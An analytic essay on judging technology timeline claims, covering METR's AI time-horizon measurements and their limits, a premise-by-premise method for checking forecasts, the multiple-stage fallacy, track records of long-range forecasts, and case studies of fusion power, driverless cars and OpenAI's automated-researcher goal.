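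Barry's note shows how a handful of tasks can have this effect. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. When he left them out, most systems' time horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research engineering problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop is mostly noise from having so few long tasks. He also thinks METR has probably overestimated the length of its longest tasks, because extreme values tend to be exaggerated in noisy data.

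### How much reliability the goal needs

A system that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who cannot easily check its work. The fitted curve gives a time horizon for any success rate q:

h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

On its earlier set of tasks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. The odds of success at 80 per cent are 4 to 1, so 4^(1/β) = 289/27, which makes 1/β about 1.71. The rest of the curve follows:

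| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 98% | 22 seconds |

Kwa writes that tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. If the curve kept its shape, the 98 per cent time horizon would need to double 9.6 times to reach today's 50 per cent time horizon. That would take a little over three years if each doubling took four months, and five and a half years if each took seven.

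But the 22 seconds is due more to the formula than to Claude Opus 4.5. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. As a test, Barry counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50 per cent time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

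Kwa warns that nobody can fit time horizons at 99 per cent or above with current data. He thinks this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. That number is reasonable, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 per cent were faulty, no system could score above 98 per cent, and every system's 99 per cent time horizon would come out as zero.

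Reliability seems to have grown more slowly than the headline 50 per cent time horizon. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI gives the best system of that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a time horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. By Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon had grown almost fivefold, but the 80 per cent horizon had grown less than twofold. Part of this difference may come from the curve fitting, because Barry finds that reasonable alternative curves can double the 80 per cent horizon for recent systems.

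### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

In its formula, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, that could take any shape as long as it never fell.

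Task difficulty turned out to rise very little between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and to follow close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A model using this curve, fitted to some families of tasks, predicted the results on others better than METR's model did on all twelve scores used. Most of the improvement came from systems of GPT-4's generation, whose time horizons lie in or near the flat part of the curve.

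Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives some support to the exponential growth. They estimated each system's ability directly, in arbitrary units, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these estimates, the points fell almost exactly on METR's, closer than the time horizons from their improved method did. The steady line therefore seems to track something real about the systems, though perhaps not quite their time horizons.

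This partly revives the objection about the unknown threshold. People could read METR's chart because its heights stood for human working time. If the heights are really abilities in arbitrary units, a forecaster needs the conversion curve to find the height for 167 hours, but the tasks that determine the curve are at most 30 hours long. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could turn unusually flat or steep again beyond a day. A system that manages day-long tasks would be almost ready for month-long ones if the curve is flat between the two, but could be years away from them at the same rate of progress if it is steep.

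In an early 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a reason to expect a flat stretch. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to complete projects of any length, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

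### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers domains outside software, including self-driving and computer use. Kwa reports that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

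A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If visual computer use improved at one doubling every seven months, it would trail software by three to four years. That is a long delay, but visual computer use would still reach the same time horizons, provided that its trend is real and about as steep. For some work there may be no meaningful time horizon to extrapolate. Nguyen and Fithian say that how long METR's video-understanding tasks took humans had little to do with whether an AI succeeded. Kwa mentions a set of freelance programming jobs in which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the success rate, and he says he still doesn't know why.

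The widest test is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of AI output on these tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. AI improved across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few.

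Nguyen and Fithian report that the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly in this study. When that happens, METR's formula exaggerates progress. If success on 90-minute tasks rises from 60 to 70 per cent and β is 0.6, about its value for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent time horizon rises from about 3 hours to 6. If β is 0.2, which means that task length matters much less, the same improvement raises the horizon from 11 hours to 104.

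Mertens and colleagues instead extrapolate the success rate. If recent trends persist, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Between the two dates, the odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3, and if they keep growing at that rate, the success rate will reach about 93 per cent in mid-2030. We can infer little from this about work that needs a higher success rate or better than minimal quality.

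### Hour-long tasks and hour-long work

The popular argument from AI benchmark trends to dates is weakest where it moves from the tasks that METR measures to most things that people do. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that AI now matches people on tasks of about six hours, and that this length doubles about every five months. The commenter concludes that in five years AI will match people on tasks of months to years, which seems enough for most things that people do. That forecast of task length is if anything too low, since twelve doublings turn six hours into about twelve years of full-time work.

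If a time horizon measured on a benchmark carried over to real work, AI should already have automated most work that comes in pieces of an hour or less. In 2025, when the best systems had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails. Its answer was partly that the systems were unreliable and partly that time horizons depend on which tasks are tested. On a test of simple computer use, people scored about 73 per cent and typically needed under two minutes per task, while the best AI scored a little over 40 per cent. On chess, the computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days.

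Epoch AI's other explanation is that real tasks depend on context. An AI can easily write a polite reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or what she told the sender last week. To supply this context, people would have to record their conversations and give the AI access to them, which would raise privacy problems. METR designs each of its tasks to include everything needed to solve it, so missing context isn't a problem there.

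METR tried to measure this gap in its original paper. It scored its longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment or the lack of an automatic score. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Progress was about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is some evidence that the trend applies to messier work, but none of the tasks was very messy. METR also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same work, because they did not know the code. An AI's time horizon may therefore be far shorter than the chart suggests when the AI is compared with an experienced employee.

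*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a forum essay from 2025, takes the objection further. It argues that AI will tend to do best on problems for which someone can write an automatic test, because people already know what a solution looks like and companies can train AI on them. The writer sees no evidence that such problems lie on a continuum with inventing new science, and repeats Dreyfus's complaint about first steps by comparing METR's extrapolation to using Stone Age canoeing records to forecast a Moon landing.

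Commenters replied that the trend is an observation and does not depend on a theory of why it holds. That is a fair defence of the trend, but the writer was questioning what it would lead to. Even steady growth on one set of tasks cannot show that a different ability will appear by the predicted date.

Newer evidence partly supports this. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models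 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, and concludes that the systems manage far shorter tasks there than the charts imply. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference lasts, even the growth rate in METR's trend would not apply to real research.

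### Forecasts that were too slow

Kwa accepts most of the criticisms of individual time horizons but stands by the slope of the trend. METR's measurements span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so a line drawn through all of them hardly changes if GPT-2's time horizon was three seconds rather than half a second. He regards the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projected date for month-long tasks as the paper's two important results. He is less sure about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, and a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort it.

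Forecasters who allowed for the trend have still been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40 hours. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 reached half of the predicted 24 hours. METR's test set had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people over 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could still be measured. Her 2020 estimate had also been too late. Ge and colleagues' fitted S-curve failed in February 2026 too.

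AI may also be shortening the doubling time by speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

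This result has less public evidence behind it than METR's other work, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR attributes around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain.

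The size of the speed-up surprised several specialists. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Errors on the slow side do not make the dates any firmer. Kwa describes a timelines model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one number sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing that number moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there are few data to pin it down. A simple example shows why it has so much influence. Let the next doubling take six months:

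| Each further doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 years |
| the same time | 5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 8 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings take only five years. This makes some sense, since a system that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon. But over the first two or three doublings, the rows differ by only a few months, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements.

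### Which goals the trend bears on

METR's trend is good evidence about when AI systems will succeed about half the time at self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. The trend has held for years and across very different systems, and this goal is close to what METR measures. The evidence is strongest for tasks that take people up to about a day. For month-long tasks, it depends on how ability converts to human time, which nobody has measured at that length.

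The trend has also helped to rule out early dates. When AI systems could not finish an hour-long programming task, few people expected them to take over AI research within the year. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule this out in the near future. She put the chance of full automation by the end of the year at 10 per cent, mainly because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. Much of AI research is programming, so the time horizon is relevant to this goal, but it measures only part of what the goal requires.

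The time-horizon trend is a poor guide to when AI will take over whole jobs, which also depends on reliability, context and work that can't be scored automatically. Success rates like those of Mertens and colleagues are a better starting point. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over to AI. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

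There is still no threshold for human-level intelligence in general, or for the ability to kill everyone, and people do not even agree on what the goal is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median forecast in the same survey for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, was 2116.

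## Testing a timeline claim premise by premise

Anyone who hears that a technology will reach some goal by a given date can check the claim in seven steps.

1. State the goal so that anyone could tell whether it had arrived. "Fusion by 2035" might mean a laboratory record or a power station that sells electricity, and decades could separate the two.
2. Name the tool and the measure. A ceiling belongs to a particular tool and a trend to a particular measure, so nobody can test a claim about "progress" in general.
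3. Ask what drives the improvement, and whether anyone knows of a ceiling. Past data rarely show one in time, but an engineer's calculation or a look at the budget sometimes does.
4. Ask how anyone found the level that the goal requires. They may have calculated it, measured it on something that already works, or picked a round number.
5. List what else the goal needs, and find out whether it is advancing. The goal has to wait for whichever part comes last.
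6. Ask which other tools could reach the goal, since a limit on one need not apply to the others.
7. Only then give a date, with a range. People who start from a date tend to accept whatever premises support it.

The answers often come from people who are raising money for the technology. The National Research Council tells forecasters to expect bias when a source has an interest in how others interpret the data. A company's date may also be a target that managers deliberately set early for their own staff.

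### Multiplying the premises

Suppose that someone claims a goal will arrive by 2035, and that a forecaster settles on the following invented figures. There is an 80 per cent chance that the measure gets to the supposed level in time. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that the goal needs no more than that level. If both of these hold, there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing else is missing. The chance that the goal arrives in this way is

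0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

If it doesn't, there may still be a 15 per cent chance that another route gets there by 2035. That raises the total to

0.28 + 0.72 × 0.15 ≈ 0.39

Every premise looked at least as likely as not, but the claim is probably false. The calculation also shows where more research would help. Certainty about continuation would raise the claim's probability from 0.28 to only 0.35, while certainty about sufficiency would raise it to 0.56. These figures are rough, since adding 0.1 to each of the three premises would raise the result to 0.43, and subtracting 0.1 from each would lower it to 0.17.

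Each probability should be conditional on the earlier premises being true. If a measure reaches a difficult level on time, that suggests the field has money and good engineers, so the other things the goal needs are more likely to be ready too. Someone who would give those things a 40 per cent chance on their own might therefore be right to use 50 per cent here. The 15 per cent for another route must be conditional on the main route having failed. If the main route failed for lack of a part that every route needs, 15 per cent is too high.

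### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any event look improbable. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many steps, giving each a middling probability and multiplying them to get a low one. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him about even odds at each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

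Yudkowsky thinks that people who do this usually forget to make each figure conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage and a weak one has 10 per cent. Each stage then looks like an even bet, and multiplying six even bets gives 1.6 per cent. The correct calculation is

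0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

A candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, and so has an 82 per cent chance at the second.

He adds that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1, and that they overlook ways around a step. *Technology Forecasting* gives the example of cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. A critic might give a 10 per cent chance to each of four steps: the person dies in a hospital, they are preserved within hours, the storage company survives, and doctors can regrow a healthy body. Multiplying these gives one in 10,000. But someone who dies elsewhere can still be preserved, nobody knows how long a delay is too long, and customers may stay preserved even if the company goes bankrupt.

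These problems don't justify dismissing every such calculation. Events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, so Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove Silver wrong. People who never split a claim into steps have the opposite problem, because a vivid story of success can make them overlook how many things must go right. Forecasters can reduce both risks by using few premises, including a probability for other routes to the outcome, and also estimating the probability of the whole claim directly. If the two results are far apart, they can look for the step responsible.

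### How often dated forecasts come true

A forecaster can look at how earlier forecasts turned out to decide how wide a range should be. Few people have checked technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018) checked one group of these in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* and summarised the earlier studies.

Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right, but fewer than about half of those in other fields were. He suggests that in 1967 computing and communications already had steady trends in cost and capability that forecasters could extend. This is some of the best evidence for extrapolation over long periods.

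Fye and colleagues (2013) examined forecasts that named a year and counted one as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted waiting time. An event predicted in ten years, for example, had to happen between year 7 and year 13. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more did, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. If these results carry over, a forecast of "in 15 years, give or take four or five" should be wrong about six times out of seven. Quantitative methods did better than judgement.

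Kott and Perconti got a much higher number. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and at least four of them scored each statement. The average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, much the same pattern Albright had found.

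The gap between 0.76 and 14 per cent comes largely from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived ten years early counted as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues required it to arrive near a particular year. Kott and Perconti also gave full marks for a tested prototype anywhere in the developed world, even if no army had bought it. Some of the statements they scored were also fairly safe. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another was that no ground or air vehicle would have one, so one of the two was almost certain to be right.

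Vague forecasts are harder to assess. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest, such as a "growing role of information", and rewrote the rest. If a source had said that a technology was possible given enough progress, they rewrote this as a plain statement that it would be available. The scientists still had to guess what some forecasters had meant, and may have guessed differently. The average of 0.76 therefore applies to the restated forecasts, which may be clearer and make stronger claims than the originals. As Kott and Perconti acknowledge, it also excludes technologies that nobody predicted.

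### Fusion power

In this section, the goal for fusion is a plant that sells more electricity than it buys over a full year. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that release energy when their nuclei join. The main tools are the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the hot fuel, and lasers that crush a small capsule of fuel.

Physicists track progress by the triple product, n × T × τ. Here n is the density of the fuel, T its temperature and τ the confinement time, which is roughly how long the fuel would stay hot without further heating. Fusion power grows with the square of the density and, in the most useful range of temperatures, roughly with the square of the temperature. The heat in the fuel is proportional to nT and leaks away over the time τ, so the power lost is proportional to nT/τ. Dividing the power produced by the power lost gives

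n²T² ÷ (nT/τ) = nTτ

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected the results of fusion experiments since the 1950s, and Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, brought them up to date. These are some of their values for tokamaks:

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
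| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC | 2027 (projected) | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| ITER | 2039 (projected) | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From 1969 to 1984 the record doubled about every 14 months. If that trend had continued, a tokamak would have matched ITER's projected value by about 1991. But the doubling time lengthened to four years, and no tokamak has beaten the record set in 1995. Wurzel and Hsu report the usual explanation that each further step needed an enormously expensive machine. ITER will cost more than $25 billion. The tokamak had not reached a physical ceiling, so a forecaster in 1984 needed to ask who would pay for the next machines.

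The early trend was also less impressive than it looked. Alcator C's fuel was at 1.5 keV (about 17 million °C), while deuterium and tritium need roughly 10 to 30 keV. A longer confinement time can make up for lower density, but Wurzel and Hsu warn that neither confinement time nor density can make up for a low temperature.

The required level is better known than in most forecasts, but physicists state it as a gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant is likely to need a gain of about 20 or more for magnetic designs and 100 or more for lasers. The triple product is an imperfect guide to gain. TFTR's record experiment had a gain of 0.16, while JET reached 0.63 in 1997 with a triple product about 40 per cent lower.

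The first experiment to get past a gain of 1 used lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at its target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. That is a gain of 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity to produce the light, and the fusion energy was about 1 per cent of that.

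NIF reached a gain of 2.4 in February 2024 and 4.1 in April 2025, when it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. Part of the improvement came from the capsule. According to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), engineers replaced a sharp-edged tungsten layer in its shell with a gradual one, so that less of the shell mixed with the fuel. Two experiments with the new design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable experiment with the old one.

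From the 2022 experiment to April 2025, NIF's best gain doubled about every 19 months. At that pace, the gain would reach 100 in late 2032. However, the April 2025 result was still the record 19 months later, when the gain would have been about 8 if the trend had continued.

An energy budget shows why a laser-driven plant needs a gain of around 100. Suppose that better lasers turn 10 per cent of their electricity into light and that the plant turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity. At a gain of 25, the plant only just powers its own lasers, because 0.1 × 25 × 0.4 = 1. At a gain of 100, it produces four times the electricity its lasers use and can sell three quarters of its output.

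A plant would also have to fire its laser 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO, while NIF fires a few hundred times a year. At ten shots a second, the plant would use 864,000 capsules a day. With a gain of 100 and laser pulses of 2.5 megajoules, each capsule would leave about 21 kilowatt-hours to sell, worth roughly a dollar at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Each capsule must therefore cost far less than a dollar, but NIF's are precision-made and cost thousands. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which recently raised $450 million, announced that it would work with NIF's parent laboratory on cheaper capsules and more suitable lasers.

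Tokamaks do not need the capsules but share other difficulties. Fast neutrons carry about 80 per cent of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion and damage the surrounding materials. Tritium is scarce and has a half-life of 12.3 years. A plant that sold a gigawatt of electricity would burn roughly 140 kg of it a year, several times the world's civilian stock, so it would have to breed its own. Wurzel and Hsu add reliability, maintenance, licensing and cost, and call a high triple product "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for commercial fusion. None of these other requirements has a record of progress like the triple product's.

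There are many other routes, and most private companies have chosen designs with poorer results so far because they expect them to be cheaper to build and easier to sell. Cheaper machines could speed up progress because engineers can build the next one sooner, and the companies can also draw on more than 65 years of research. But most of these designs burn the same fuel and must withstand the same neutrons, so the same problem could delay them all.

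Some companies promise fusion power soon. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building SPARC, plans a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion intends to recover electricity directly from its magnets, which would lower the gain it needs. But it plans to use deuterium and helium-3, which must be heated to a higher temperature and need a much higher triple product. The schedules for SPARC and ITER have both slipped since Wurzel and Hsu's first paper, and ITER will not generate electricity.

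One might estimate the chance of a plant of any design by 2035 by putting continuation at 0.7, the threshold at 0.8 and sufficiency, the chance that everything else is ready by then, at 0.15. Multiplying these gives about 0.08, and a 5 per cent chance that some less advanced design gets there first raises the total to about 0.13. Specialists will dispute these figures, but to get even odds with the other estimates unchanged, they would have to put sufficiency at about 0.85. A reasonable range for the first such plant seems to be the early 2030s to the 2060s, with the middle somewhere in the 2040s.

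### Driverless cars

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his elder son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, wouldn't need one. The following year Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

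The most quoted measure was the distance between disengagements, meaning the occasions when the software fails or the safety driver has to take over. California makes companies report them. These are the figures for Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016:

| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 |
| 2016 | 5,130 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 |
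| 2021 | 8,000 |

American drivers have about one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. Between 2015 and 2016, Google's figure improved about fourfold. At that rate, it would have reached 500,000 miles in early 2020, close to several of the promised dates.

Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the next year's figure barely rose. The threshold of 500,000 miles was also doubtful. It may have been too demanding, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. But the public also cares about deaths, which happen about once every 90 million miles. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At Google's testing rate in California that year, this would have taken over 400 years.

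The distance between disengagements also depended on where the companies drove and which disengagements they decided to report. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix. In 2021 its distance between disengagements fell by almost three quarters as it did more of its testing in the crowded streets of San Francisco, where it was preparing to offer driverless rides.

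Forecasters also could not have used the measure to predict which companies would succeed. In 2020 General Motors' subsidiary Cruise reported 28,500 miles per disengagement, almost the same as Waymo. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise needed the trust of regulators as well as good software, and California suspended its permit after the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024.

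In late 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities, and Baidu runs similar services in China. Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025. These services cover areas the companies have chosen and mapped, and remote staff help the cars in unclear situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some while waiting for that help, and the company suspended its service.

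Whether the forecasts came true therefore depends on the goal. A 2015 prediction that ordinary people would be able to hail a driverless car somewhere in America by the end of 2020 would have come true with less than three months to spare. But Ford gave up its plan in 2022, Lyft had almost no driverless rides in 2021, and no Tesla made Musk's journey in time. No car can yet drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could. The companies reached a narrower goal by choosing easier places to drive. The disengagement trend did not predict this, but a list of other ways to reach the goal might have included it.

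### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and said that the company might fail completely. He also announced a goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company had reached the intern goal, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

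Altman's word "true" makes the goal for 2028 ambiguous. It could mean a system that completes a project someone else has chosen, or one that is also as good as OpenAI's own scientists at choosing problems. In their advice to governments, Sarma and colleagues suggest a milestone that is easier to check: AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone outside the company would still need to measure that share.

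Time horizons give some support to the premise that progress will continue. If they double every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, they will reach about 140 hours by March 2028. If they double every four months, they will reach about 900. But nobody has shown what time horizon an automated researcher needs, and the trend is weak evidence about research judgement, the ability AI systems most obviously lack.

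OpenAI can change its methods, so a ceiling on the present ones would not prove that it will miss its target. A rival's success would not count towards that target, though it would matter just as much to everyone else. OpenAI seems more likely than not to have a system by March 2028 that carries out projects people have chosen. Perhaps one in four is a reasonable chance that it will have one by then that also chooses projects well, with a range of arrival dates from 2027 to the late 2030s. Past experience offers little help in correcting these figures because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasts of artificial general intelligence have no resolved cases to learn from.
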